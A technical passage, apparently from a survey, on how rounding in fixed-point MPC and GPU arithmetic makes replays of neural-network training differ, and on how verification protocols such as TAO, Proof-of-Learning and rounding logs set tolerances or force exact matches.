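| 203 | 63 | 50 and 208 | 2 |
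| 201 | 65 | 50 and 209 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 and 193 | 194, which stands for −62 |

The first two rows show the usual error, which is less than one unit in the last place. The rounding direction is random, and the chance of rounding up equals the fraction that the division discards. For 0.1 × 0.3, local truncation gives 1,967 in about 22% of runs and 1,966 in the rest, so the average over many runs is correct. If a product is $3 \times 10^{-6}$, truncation gives zero about 80% of the time, and the other 20% of the time it gives 0.0000153, which is about five times the correct value.

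The last row shows the rare large error. The shares 6 and 4 add up to 10 without wrapping round, whereas the rule relies on the wrap. If the secret is smaller than $2^{\ell_x}$ in size, this happens with probability at most

$$2^{\,\ell_x + 1 - \ell}.$$

With a 64-bit modulus, $f = 16$ and $\ell_x = 40$, which allows products up to 256, the bound is $2^{-23}$, or about one in 8.4 million. A network with 25 million weights needs at least one truncation for each weight's gradient. At the bound, 25 million truncations would produce about three large errors on average, each shifting the decoded number by $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. If the products stay below 1, the expected number of large errors falls to about 0.01.

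A verifier who saw a gradient of four billion would suspect an arithmetic error and run the replay again. If a committee reveals only whether the client passed, the error would go unnoticed and an honest client would fail.

More fractional bits make the grid finer but also make these failures more likely. For products up to 256, the bound on the failure probability rises to one in 32,768 at $f = 20$ and one in 128 at $f = 24$.

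*Probabilistic truncation* uses a random mask to hide the secret $x$ while dividing it by $2^f$. The parties hold shares of a random number $r$ and of $r/2^f$ rounded down. They reveal $x + r$, divide it publicly by $2^f$, and subtract their shares of the rounded $r/2^f$. This method also rounds up or down at random, and its result is badly wrong when $x + r$ wraps around.

Attrapadung, Hamada and colleagues (2021), in *Adam in Private*, analysed this failure for several earlier systems. With a $k$-bit modulus, $\ell$-bit inputs and $\tau$ truncations, the probability of at least one large error is

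$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{\,\ell - k}\right)^{\tau}.$$

They put this above 90% for 15 passes over MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with $k = 64$ and $\ell = 36$. They add that one such error need not ruin the training, though many can change the result substantially. But if a verifier compares individual gradients, a single large error can determine whether the check passes.

Their method computes, in shared form, whether the shares wrapped round, then subtracts the effect. This removes the large errors as long as the secret is less than half the modulus, or less than a quarter in the version that also guards against cheating parties. Earlier systems had to keep the secret far smaller. When the modulus is a prime one less than a power of two, as in their method, the result is either the rounded-down value or one more, still depending on the random shares.

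*Deterministic truncation* also has to compute the last unit, which depends on whether the low-order bits of the two shares produce a carry. Neither party can tell this alone, so they need a secure comparison, one of the most resource-intensive operations in MPC. The same secret then always gives the same result.

### Exponentials, reciprocals and square roots

The linear parts of a network need only additions and multiplications. Softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, also needs exponentials and division, as does the activation function tanh. Normalisation layers and the Adam optimizer need square roots. MPC systems usually compute all of these operations by repeated multiplication, which adds approximation error to the rounding error.

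For the exponential, Knott and colleagues and You and colleagues use the limit formula

$$e^x \approx \left(1 + \frac{x}{2^m}\right)^{2^m},$$

which takes $m$ squarings. The result is always slightly too small, by a fraction of roughly $x^2/2^{m+1}$. With eight squarings it gives 2.7130 for $e$ instead of 2.7183, which is 0.2% too low. At $x = 4$ it is 3% too low.

More squarings improve the formula but amplify the rounding, because each squaring doubles the relative error it receives. The table shows both effects at $x = 1$ and $f = 16$:

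| Squarings | Error of the formula | Effect of being one step off at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 0.02% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 0.01% | 6% |

This fits the results of You and colleagues, who compared secure exponentials of 100,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 with PyTorch's results. With fewer than five squarings, the truncation method made no noticeable difference. Beyond a certain point, more squarings barely helped, which the researchers attribute to having only 16 fractional bits.

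For a reciprocal $1/a$, both systems use Newton's method, which improves a guess $x_n$ by computing

$$x_{n+1} = x_n(2 - a x_n).$$

From a first guess of 0.3, the next two guesses for 1/3 are 0.33 and 0.3333. Each round squares the relative error, so a good first guess converges quickly, but a very small guess roughly doubles each round until it gets close. You et al. got correct answers only when the first guess had the same sign as $a$, so they add a secure comparison for inputs of unknown sign.

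Attrapadung and colleagues avoid poor first guesses by rescaling. The parties shift the secret number so that it lies between 1/2 and 1, without learning how far they shifted it. Writing it as $1 - u$, they compute

$$\frac{1}{1-u} \approx (1+u)(1+u^2)(1+u^4)(1+u^8)(1+u^{16}).$$

These five factors multiply out to the power series up to $u^{31}$. The approximation error is at most $2^{-31}$, so rounding in the multiplications matters more.

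They compute the inverse square root $1/\sqrt{x}$ similarly, by iterating $y_{n+1} = y_n(3 - x y_n^2)/2$ from a first guess of 1. For $x = 0.5$, the guesses are 1, 1.25, 1.387 and 1.413, approaching the true value of about 1.4142. For exponentials, they look up the contribution of the high-order bits in a precomputed table and use a short power series only for the small remainder, where it converges quickly.

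Adam divides by the square root of an average of squared gradients, and squaring makes small numbers much smaller. With $f = 16$ fractional bits, the square of any gradient below about 0.0028 encodes to zero. Attrapadung and colleagues therefore give each quantity its own scale. In their softmax example, the probabilities get 23 fractional bits, while the large sum of exponentials gets a scale of $2^{-4}$, so it is stored in multiples of 16.

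Softmax combines the errors of the operations it uses. Suppose a classifier gives the right answer a score of 4 and the only alternative a score of 0. The exact probability of the wrong answer is 0.01799, but the limit formula with eight squarings gives 0.01854, even if all the other arithmetic is exact. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the scores is the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities, so it is 3% too large here. The backward pass carries this error into every earlier layer.

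MPC can compute some functions exactly. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, needs only a comparison and a multiplication. Pentyala and colleagues designed a network for predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins that uses only ReLU, maximum and linear operations on the secret data. Its secure predictions differed from the ordinary ones by 0.015% on average. They tested only predictions. Gradients are harder to match because the derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. If a unit's input is slightly negative on the GPU and slightly positive in MPC, its output barely differs, but its whole contribution to the gradient is present in MPC and absent on the GPU.

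### Measured gradient errors

The PriFFT paper compares two versions of its system with plaintext training. Both versions use 16 fractional bits and a 64-bit modulus. One uses *interactive truncation*, taken from Knott and colleagues' library, for every multiplication. The other uses it for matrix multiplications but uses local truncation for exponentials, reciprocals and the other special functions.

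They froze the main body of the language model BERT and used 32 examples to compute the weight gradients of the pooler, a small layer that turns BERT's output into a single summary. With local truncation, most errors lay between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$, which they describe as minor compared with the gradients. They describe the errors with interactive truncation as smaller.

If these are absolute errors, as the comparison with the gradients suggests, the upper end is about 66 grid steps. A single truncation is normally off by less than one step, so most of an error that size must come from accumulated rounding and the approximated functions. The experiment covers one layer near the output. In a full replay, the error would also pass through the backward computation of all the layers that PriFFT froze.

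The effect on the finished models was small but consistent. You et al. fine-tuned nine language models on four tasks. Plaintext training scored highest every time, and training with local truncation scored lowest. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points with interactive truncation and by 1.4 to 3.5 points with local truncation. Local truncation is faster, however. For one batch of 32 examples on the smaller BERT model, it cut communication from 192 MB to 39 MB.

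They suggest that training tolerates these errors partly because each update averages over many examples. Averaging reduces truncation errors because truncation rounds up with probability equal to the discarded fraction, which makes the expected error zero. It doesn't remove the limit formula's error, because the formula always underestimates the exponential.

*Adam in Private* analyzes single operations. Attrapadung and colleagues report arithmetic with 23 bits of accuracy, which they consider comparable to single precision. On MNIST, their system matched the accuracy of ordinary training with the Python library scikit-learn. But similar model accuracy is weak evidence that a replay would closely match the original training run.

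### Why two MPC runs differ

With local or probabilistic truncation, two MPC replays can differ even with the same data, software and machines, because the rounding depends on fresh random numbers. If the discarded fractions are evenly spread, the two results will differ by one in the last place in roughly a third of truncations, and later multiplications carry those differences forward.

PyTorch's deterministic mode doesn't help, because the randomness comes from the protocol. The parties could repeat a run exactly by saving and reusing their random numbers, but reusing them on other data would be unsafe, because subtracting two values hidden by the same mask reveals the difference between the secrets. Deterministic truncation is the other remedy, but it adds overhead.

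Two MPC systems can also differ in ways that averaging over runs would not remove, because they may use different numbers of fractional bits or squarings, or different initial guesses. A declared procedure for an MPC replay has to specify all of these and the truncation method.

### A fixed step and a relative error

Floating-point rounding grows roughly in proportion to the number it affects, while fixed-point rounding has the same maximum size for all numbers. The table gives the largest error from storing a number of about each size once, which is half the gap between neighbouring values there:

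| Number | FP32 | BF16 | Fixed point, $f = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.004 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.001 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.000003 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (it becomes zero) |

Fixed point with 16 fractional bits is more precise than BF16 for numbers above about 0.004 and less precise for numbers below about 0.002. It is less precise than FP32 for anything below about 128.

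The smallest gradients in an MPC replay often have relative errors of 100%, though large ones can agree closely. An absolute tolerance suits the grid better, but one wide enough for the grid's errors would also let a cheating provider change many small coordinates undetected. A verifier needs a boundary calibrated on the differences between GPU and MPC gradients, and can't simply reuse a tolerance measured between two GPUs.

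MPC can also work in floating point, which would make the rounding relative again, but Pentyala and colleagues note that this is inefficient. In fixed point, the parties can add two shared numbers without exchanging messages. In floating point, they must compare two secret exponents, shift one number by a secret distance, add, find the leading bit of the result and round. The rescaling step that Attrapadung and colleagues use for reciprocals also has to find a leading bit. It does this by splitting the secret into shared bits, which takes one more round of messages than there are bits.

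Even floating-point MPC would reproduce a GPU's results bit for bit only if the parties added the terms in the same order as the GPU's kernels and cut off low-order bits the same way as its tensor cores.

### Passive and active security

All these errors arise even when every party follows the protocol. A protocol has *passive* security if it keeps the data private from parties who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. *Active* security also covers parties who deviate from the protocol in any way.

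The difference matters for a committee that checks training. With additive shares, a member who adds 65,536 to its share of a gradient coordinate raises the decoded value by 1 at $f = 16$. A passively secure protocol does not detect this, so one dishonest member could make an honest client fail. If the member also knew what a cheating client had changed, it could cancel out the change and make that client pass.

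PriFFT and the system of Pentyala and colleagues offer two-party passive security, which protects data only if the parties follow the protocol. CrypTen is also passively secure, and it keeps data private even if all but one of the parties pool what they see. Attrapadung and colleagues provide both passive and active security for three parties, of whom at most one is corrupt. Their active version is secure *with abort*, which means the honest parties stop if they detect cheating. A corrupt party can prevent a verdict but has only a negligible chance of changing it unnoticed.

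Active security requires extra checks, which add computation and communication. It does not make the arithmetic more accurate, so an honest client's gradient will still differ from the committee's.

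## How large the differences are and how to measure them

A verifier can calculate the most that rounding could change a result, or measure how much results differ between honest runs. The calculated limit is often hundreds of times larger than the measured differences, so using it as the tolerance leaves room for tampering. The size of the difference also depends on whether the verifier compares weights, gradients or intermediate results, and on how it summarises millions of small differences.

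### Rounding error in a sum

The standard model treats each floating-point operation as the exact result multiplied by $1+\delta$, where $|\delta|$ is at most $u$, the *unit roundoff* ($2^{-24}$ in FP32 and $2^{-8}$ in BF16). When a computer adds $n$ numbers one after another, the first number passes through $n-1$ additions and picks up a factor of this kind from each. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, a protocol for checking the outputs of neural networks, give the resulting worst-case bound as

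$$|\hat{s}-s| \le \gamma_{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{ku}{1-ku},$$

where $s$ is the exact sum and $\hat{s}$ the computed one. When $nu$ is small, the right-hand side is roughly $n \cdot u \cdot \sum|x_i|$. The bound holds only while $(n-1)u$ is below 1. A running total in BF16 reaches that limit at 257 terms, so long sums need a more precise total.

The bound depends on the order of addition. If the numbers are added in pairs, each one passes through about $\log_2 n$ additions, so for 32,768 terms the factor multiplying $u$ falls from 32,767 to 15.

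The worst case requires every rounding error to push the same way. If the errors are independent and average zero, most of them offset one another and the bound grows with $\sqrt{n}$ instead. It is then about

$$4u\sqrt{n}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|$$

with a probability of at least 99.93%. The assumption can fail, however. Adding ones to 256 in BF16 loses 1 every time, so the error grows in proportion to the number of additions. NVIDIA's tensor cores round towards zero, so their errors need not average out either.

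Cancellation explains why both bounds are so loose. Take a weight gradient that sums 32,768 products, each 0.001 in size with a random sign. The sizes add up to about 33, but the total is typically only about 0.18. For one-by-one addition in FP32, the estimates are:

| Estimate | Error | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 0.064 | 35% |
| $\sqrt{n}$ bound | 0.0014 | 0.8% |
| Likely error | about 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0003% |

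The rounding error in each addition is proportional to the running total, which stays small because positive and negative terms cancel. The bounds use the sum of the terms' absolute values, which does not account for this cancellation.

Cancellation increases the relative error. If the total were $10^{-6}$ instead of 0.18, the same likely error would be more than half of the total. A gradient coordinate close to zero can therefore differ by 100% between two honest runs, or change sign. Two GPUs also make separate errors, so their results can differ by up to twice the error bound for a single GPU.

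### How a difference grows during a replay

Once two parties have slightly different weights, they compute different gradients even if they make no further rounding errors. If their weights differ by a small vector $d$, then

$$\nabla L(W+d) - \nabla L(W) \approx H d.$$

$H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entries give the rate at which each weight's gradient changes as each weight changes. For a model with one weight $w$ and loss $(3w-5)^2$, the Hessian is 18, so two parties whose weights differ by 0.001 get gradients that differ by 0.018.

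Each step of plain gradient descent then changes the weight difference to

$$d_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,d_t - \eta\,\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon_t$ is the new rounding difference between the two gradients. What happens to the old difference depends on the curvature of the loss:

- With a curvature of 18 and a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies the old difference by 0.82, so it fades.
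- With a curvature of −18, each step multiplies it by 1.18. If the curvature stayed the same, the difference would grow about 15 million times in 100 steps.
- With zero curvature, old differences stay and new ones add to them. After $s$ steps the total is about $\sqrt{s}$ times one step's difference if the errors are independent, and $s$ times if they all push the same way.

Very high curvature, above $2/\eta$, also makes differences grow. A large network has directions of all these kinds at once, and they change during training. A verifier can't predict the discrepancy after 1,000 steps from theory and has to measure it. Starting the replay from a recorded checkpoint resets $d$ to zero, which is why shorter replays usually match better.

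Adam can enlarge a difference in a single step. On its first step, with the usual settings, it moves each weight by about

$$\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|+10^{-8}},$$

which is close to the full learning rate for nearly any gradient $g$. If rounding gives a gradient of $10^{-7}$ on one GPU and $-10^{-7}$ on another, the two weights move in opposite directions by about $0.9\eta$ each.

### Where a tiny difference changes the outcome

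The Hessian formula assumes that the gradient changes smoothly with the weights, so it fails where the computation branches, as ReLU does at zero.

Rounding error can cause a larger jump when a mixture-of-experts model chooses an expert. If the two best experts for a token score 0.3000001 and 0.3000000, two GPUs that both run the model correctly may choose different experts. The size of the resulting discrepancy does not depend on the size of the rounding error.

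Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing on a tie-break rule in advance, such as taking the first option on a list whenever the scores are nearly equal. But the parties must also define "nearly equal", and the score gaps computed on two GPUs can fall on opposite sides of that threshold. The rule therefore changes where disagreements can occur but doesn't prevent them. A verifier could instead follow the provider's recorded choice if its score is within a tolerance of the best, but this lets the provider choose freely in close cases.

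Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, so a difference in one large coordinate slightly changes all the others. Clipping can also hide a deviation. If a gradient is longer than the limit, a provider who multiplies it by 100 makes the same update after clipping.

In FP16 training, small numerical differences can also determine whether a weight update happens, because the software usually skips the update when a gradient overflows. If a gradient value lands just below the FP16 maximum on one GPU and just above it on another, the first GPU updates its weights and the second skips the update.

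### One number or a profile

The most common summary of the coordinate differences $\Delta_j$ is the *L2 norm*, the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing it by the norm of the gradient gives a relative norm, which can be compared across layers or models of different scale. A verifier can also use the maximum difference or a *percentile profile*, which lists the sizes of the differences at fixed percentiles.

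Suppose a gradient has a million coordinates and a norm of 1. In one case every coordinate is off by $10^{-8}$. In the other, a single coordinate is off by $10^{-5}$ and the rest match exactly.

| Measure | All off by 10⁻⁸ | One off by 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Relative L2 norm | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Maximum | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Median | 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The first pattern looks like rounding, while the second could be a change to one chosen weight. The two can't be told apart by their norms, but their maxima differ by a factor of a thousand.

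A limit on the maximum difference has the opposite weakness. If it allows for honest runs that occasionally differ by $10^{-5}$ at one coordinate, a provider could change all million coordinates by that much. The L2 norm of the change would then be 0.01, a thousand times larger than in either case above.

A percentile profile limits both kinds of change. Su and colleagues chose one for *OVIG* because a single number can hide deviations confined to a few coordinates. The list of percentiles must include the 100th, since the 99th percentile of a million differences leaves out the 10,000 largest. Checking only a random sample of coordinates saves time but weakens this protection. A verifier who checks 1% of them will miss a single altered coordinate 99% of the time.

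The usual formula for the relative difference at a coordinate divides $\Delta_j$ by the coordinate's magnitude plus a small constant, which prevents division by zero. For coordinates near zero, the result depends mostly on that constant. Checking absolute and relative profiles together reduces this problem, because large coordinates can have large absolute differences and small ones can have large relative differences.

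None of these measures records the sign of each difference, and a profile doesn't record its position either. Suppose a provider shifts a million weights by $10^{-8}$ each, and the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight is about 0.001. The loss changes by about $10^{-8}$ if the signs are random, but by about $10^{-5}$ if the provider chooses them to match the gradient. All the measures give the same values in both cases. A check based on sizes alone therefore has to be tight enough that even a coordinated change that passes does little harm.

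### Choosing what to compare

| Quantity | What the verifier needs | How a deviation can stay small |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Two recorded checkpoints | A small learning rate or clipping shrinks it |
| Gradients | Weights and a batch | The batch may not depend on the altered weights |
| Operator outputs | Intermediate results within a step | Many small changes can each stay within tolerance |

Weights are the easiest to compare because the provider saves them anyway, but one training step usually changes them very little. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a gradient of norm 1 and weights of norm 100, plain gradient descent moves the weights by a ten-millionth of their norm. A check with a relative tolerance of $10^{-6}$ would pass even if the provider had skipped the step.

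Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, was the first check on training to use the distance between weights. They designed it to settle disputes over who trained a model and to check workers who each do part of a training run. The provider records the intermediate weights and the indices of the examples in each batch. The verifier picks some of the recorded steps, repeats them and measures the distance between its weights and the recorded ones.

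The threshold must lie between two measured distances. The lower is the reproduction error, which is the distance between an original run and an honest repeat. The upper is the reference distance, which is the distance between two models trained separately on the same data from different random starts. The reference distance gives a scale for judging the reproduction error, but it reflects the effect of entire training runs, so being well below it doesn't show that a particular step was correct. Later work found that a dishonest provider could pass the check, and Su and colleagues attribute such weaknesses to loose distance margins.

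### Comparing gradients

Comparing gradients shows a deviation before the learning rate and clipping shrink it. In *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022) made an early measurement while studying *Byzantine* workers, machines in a shared training run that may return arbitrary results through faults or malice. They trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, gave the same piece of each batch to several workers, and looked for disagreements.

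Honest gradients computed on CPUs were always identical. Those from different GPUs were not, but the floating-point errors stayed below $10^{-6}$ in every experiment. The paper doesn't define this error exactly. For GPUs, the server treated two gradients $a$ and $b$ as equal if

$$\frac{\|a-b\|_2}{\max\{\|a\|_2,\,\|b\|_2\}} \le 10^{-5}.$$

No pair of honest gradients broke this rule. Distorted gradients exceeded honest ones by at least five orders of magnitude on this measure, and Konstantinidis and colleagues report typical values between 1 and 100. The formula can't give a ratio above 2 because of the triangle inequality, so the researchers may have used a different normalisation for that comparison.

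The gap between $10^{-5}$ and 1 is still large, but it was measured on attacks designed to derail training, which need large distortions. An attacker who knew the tolerance could aim for a much smaller change. The test also compared single gradients computed from the same weights, so it did not measure how differences grow over a longer replay.

For longer replays, Su and colleagues compare gradients at the end. The verifier repeats a stretch of training, then computes one gradient at its own final weights and another at the provider's recorded final weights, using the same batch and machine. The gradients differ by approximately $Hd$, the weight difference $d$ multiplied by the Hessian $H$, so differences in weights that strongly affect the gradient count for more.

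Comparing the final gradients can miss some changes to the weights. Suppose the provider changes the embedding of a rare word that doesn't appear in the final batch, in a model that keeps its input embeddings separate from its output layer. The changed numbers aren't used to compute the loss for that batch, so the two gradients are identical. Comparing the weights directly would reveal the change. Checking both the weights and the gradient, or using several batches for the final gradient, would make such a change harder to hide.

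### Comparing operator outputs with TAO

TAO compares the outputs of individual *operators*, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax. If all earlier results agree, the verifier can run an operator on the same inputs the provider used and measure only the rounding error that operator adds.

Yao and colleagues calculate a theoretical error bound for each operator from its actual inputs. They break the operator into simple steps. At each step, they add the new rounding error to the error inherited from earlier steps, and carry the total to the next step. For softmax, the steps are to subtract the largest score, take exponentials, add them up and divide by the sum.

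For the scores 4 and 0 in FP32, the worst-case rules allow an error of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ in the second option's probability of 0.018. Two-thirds of that allowance covers rounding in the subtractions $4-4$ and $0-4$, even though both are exact. Such overestimates multiply in a deep network, so TAO doesn't carry the bounds from one operator to the next.

TAO also uses empirical thresholds. To set them, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four NVIDIA GPUs (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100) and compared each operator's outputs between every pair of GPUs. They recorded absolute and relative differences at percentiles from 1 to 100, took the largest value at each percentile over all pairs and inputs, and multiplied it by three.

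All runs used FP32 with TF32 off and deterministic settings on. For three of the models, the measured and theoretical errors were:

| Model | Measured difference | Theoretical bound |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (language) | at most 10⁻⁶ for 80% of operators | about 10⁻³ for 69% of operators |
| Qwen3-8B (language) | mostly 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | mostly 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| ResNet-152 (images) | about 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁵, with a longer tail |

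The measured differences for the two language models were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bounds, and similar in size to the differences Cooper and colleagues found in FP32 matrix multiplications.

The differences had mostly settled by the 50th input. At the percentiles tested, the running median drifted by at most 5% for nine in ten operators. This is limited support for the thresholds, which use the maximum over all runs, because a maximum can keep rising after the median has settled. The factor of three allows for some of that rise.

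#### Finding and judging a disputed operator

TAO accepts an output unless someone challenges it within a set period. A challenger reruns the model, and if the outputs differ by more than the empirical thresholds allow, the two parties search for the operator responsible:

1. The provider splits the disputed part of the model into smaller parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each.
2. The challenger recomputes the parts and picks the first one whose output exceeds the thresholds.
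3. They repeat this until only one operator remains.

With two parts per round, the search took 11 to 13 rounds on the models tested. During the search, the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as it takes to run the model once.

If the remaining operator's output breaks the theoretical bound, the provider loses the dispute. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operator and votes on whether the output meets the tighter empirical thresholds. Only this vote depends on an honest majority of the committee.

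To see how much the looser bound gives away, Yao and colleagues attacked the models with full knowledge of the checks. The attack adjusted operator outputs to change the model's prediction to a chosen target, while keeping every adjustment within the allowed limits. They grouped targets by how far they were from the original prediction. The highest success rate in any group was:

| Limit | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B | ResNet-152 |
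|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 58.6% | 12.6% | 0% |
| $\sqrt{n}$ bound | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Empirical thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A mathematically correct bound can therefore still let an attacker change the answer. The empirical thresholds blocked every attack, even when the researchers doubled or tripled them. For ResNet-152, failed attacks closed about 4% of the gap to the target at the normal thresholds, 8% at double and 12% at triple. If that trend continued, attacks would start to succeed regularly at roughly 25 times the normal thresholds, and at lower multiples on easy targets.

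TAO raised no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The empirical attack test covered 1,250 targets, so it does not rule out a similarly low rate of successful attacks.

These results are for inference, the use of a finished model. Yao and colleagues propose extending TAO to training by finding the earliest training step where the two parties disagree, then searching the operators within that step, but they didn't test this. The inference thresholds can't simply be applied to training, because training adds a backward pass, where gradients often cancel, and an optimizer that carries differences into later steps.

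### How error grows with the length of a block

Recording every operator in every training step would take far too much storage. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides training into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few consecutive steps. For every step, the provider records activations (the outputs passed between layers) and gradients at the edges between layer blocks. It records weights and optimizer state at the start and end of each block.

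The verifier repeats a block in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that the cloud provider can't tamper with. Each block starts from recorded values, so rounding errors from earlier blocks don't build up in the replay. In the tests, NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and two image models, and Intel processors checked the training.

Jin and colleagues measured the relative L2 error of the recomputed weights in BF16 and took the largest value for any layer. The error grew as blocks covered more layers or more steps. Larger blocks are cheaper to record, however. For Llama-3.1-8B, the overheads for 2,048 training examples were:

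| Block | Added training time | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers × 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB |
| 4 layers × 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB |
| 4 layers × 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB |

The growth with the number of layers contrasts with TAO, where the average difference per operator stayed roughly flat through the network apart from local spikes. The two studies used different measures, and one compared GPUs with each other while the other compared GPUs with CPUs, so the results don't directly contradict each other. However, no single growth rate applies across set-ups.

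Precision mattered most when checking inference. In BF16, the recomputed activations differed so much from the recorded ones that small malicious changes could be mistaken for ordinary numerical error. Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest changes to activations that would alter a prediction, and in many cases these changes fell within or near the BF16 error range. Switching to FP32 cut the errors by three to four orders of magnitude, well below even the smallest successful change. They recommend FP32 as the minimum precision for checking inference.

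BF16 worked better for checking weights after training. The smallest weight changes that optimisation found for planting a backdoor or altering a chosen prediction were orders of magnitude larger than the recomputation error. These attacks targeted only one example, which should make the required change as small as possible, but a better attack might need a smaller change.

The learning rate probably explains part of the contrast. Rounding error affects an activation directly, but a weight update multiplies the error in the gradient by the learning rate, which was $10^{-5}$ for the language models. This multiplication makes the weights from honest runs agree closely, but it also shrinks the effect of a false gradient, so agreement in the weights is weak evidence that the gradients were correct.

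The protocol also compares activations and gradients at the edges of each training block, which would catch some of what comparing the weights misses. In BF16, though, a tolerance wide enough to allow for numerical error in an honest run may also let deliberate changes through. Activation comparisons have this problem in inference and are likely to have it in training too.

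## Making exact matching work

If honest replays give identical bits, the verifier doesn't need a tolerance. A mismatch then means that one party departed from the procedure or that a machine malfunctioned. The parties can compare short hashes instead of whole sets of weights. Exact matching also leaves no margin for a provider to exploit. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which describes a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, argues that a provider who knows the tolerance can keep every deviation inside it and still shift the model a long way over many steps.

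The provider and verifier can get identical bits in several ways. The provider can record how it rounded, both parties can use only arithmetic that gives the same result on every machine, or the verifier can emulate the provider's GPU in software. A verifier who owns the same type of GPU can also replay the computation on it with the same software.

### Finding the step in dispute

Srivastava and colleagues compare the two Merkle trees by binary search, a method they adapted from blockchain research. If the trainer recorded 1,024 checkpoints, five steps apart, comparing ten pairs of hashes is enough to find the first checkpoint on which the trainer and the auditor disagree. A judge can then repeat the five steps before that checkpoint, instead of all 5,120, to see whose hash is right.

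A trainer who does not reveal a hash in time fails the audit, and an auditor who raises a false alarm can face a penalty too. If the client hires several auditors, one honest auditor is enough to expose a run whose weights differ from those of the declared training. But the search saves work only for the judge, because each auditor must repeat the whole run to build its own tree.

### Recording how the trainer rounded

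When two GPUs compute the same layer from the same inputs, their results usually differ only in the last few bits. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have both parties compute each layer in FP64, which has 53 bits of precision, and round the output to FP32, which has 24. Rounding away the extra 29 bits removes nearly all of the differences, so both parties usually start the next layer from identical numbers.

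The exceptions are results that lie close to the midpoint between two FP32 numbers. Just above 1, neighbouring FP32 numbers are $g = 2^{-23}$ apart. Suppose the two GPUs get results on either side of the midpoint:

| | FP64 result | Nearest FP32 number |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer's GPU | $1 + 0.50000001g$ | $1 + g$ |
| Auditor's GPU | $1 + 0.49999999g$ | $1$ |

Before rounding, the results differ by about $2 \times 10^{-15}$. After rounding, they differ by $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, 50 million times as much, so the next layer starts from different inputs.

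To prevent this, the trainer keeps a *rounding log*. If $x$ is the FP64 result and $r$ the nearest FP32 number, the trainer writes down a code $c$:

$$c = \begin{cases} 2 \text{ (up)} & \text{if } x < r \text{ and } r - x > \tau \\ 0 \text{ (down)} & \text{if } x > r \text{ and } x - r > \tau \\ 1 \text{ (ignore)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the trainer writes 2 in the log. The auditor's own result would round down, but the auditor follows the log and rounds up, so it also gets $1 + g$.

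The threshold $\tau$ is for results that are already close to an FP32 number. Suppose the trainer gets $1 + 0.99999999g$ and the auditor gets $1 + 1.00000001g$. Both round to $1 + g$, the trainer's result up and the auditor's down. If the auditor copied the trainer's direction, it would get $1 + 2g$ instead. Code 1 marks such results as needing no correction.

The whole procedure runs as follows:

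1. The trainer computes a layer's output in FP64, logs a code for each number in it, rounds the numbers to FP32 and passes them to the next layer. It does this in both the forward and backward passes.
2. Every few steps, it hashes the weights and adds the hash to its Merkle tree.
3. The auditor repeats the same layers on its own GPU and reads the log. Wherever its rounding went the other way, it switches to the trainer's direction.
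4. The auditor hashes its weights at the same steps and compares its root with the trainer's.

A higher threshold puts more 1s in the log, which makes the file easier to compress. To find the highest safe value, Srivastava and colleagues ran each type of layer on different GPUs and looked at the results that rounded differently. The thresholds were 0.305 of the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers for a convolution, 0.465 for a linear layer and 0.499 for normalisation. If results are spread evenly across the gap, the log records a direction for 39% of the convolution's outputs but only 0.2% of the normalisation layer's. These thresholds are based on the disagreements seen in testing, so a larger disagreement could still break the match.

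#### Results and costs

Srivastava and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 (23 million weights) from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 (117 million weights) on Shakespeare. They used three NVIDIA GPUs: an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti. With the log, every pairing of trainer and auditor ended with identical weights, but with rounding alone, the models diverged.

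| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's step | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's step | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
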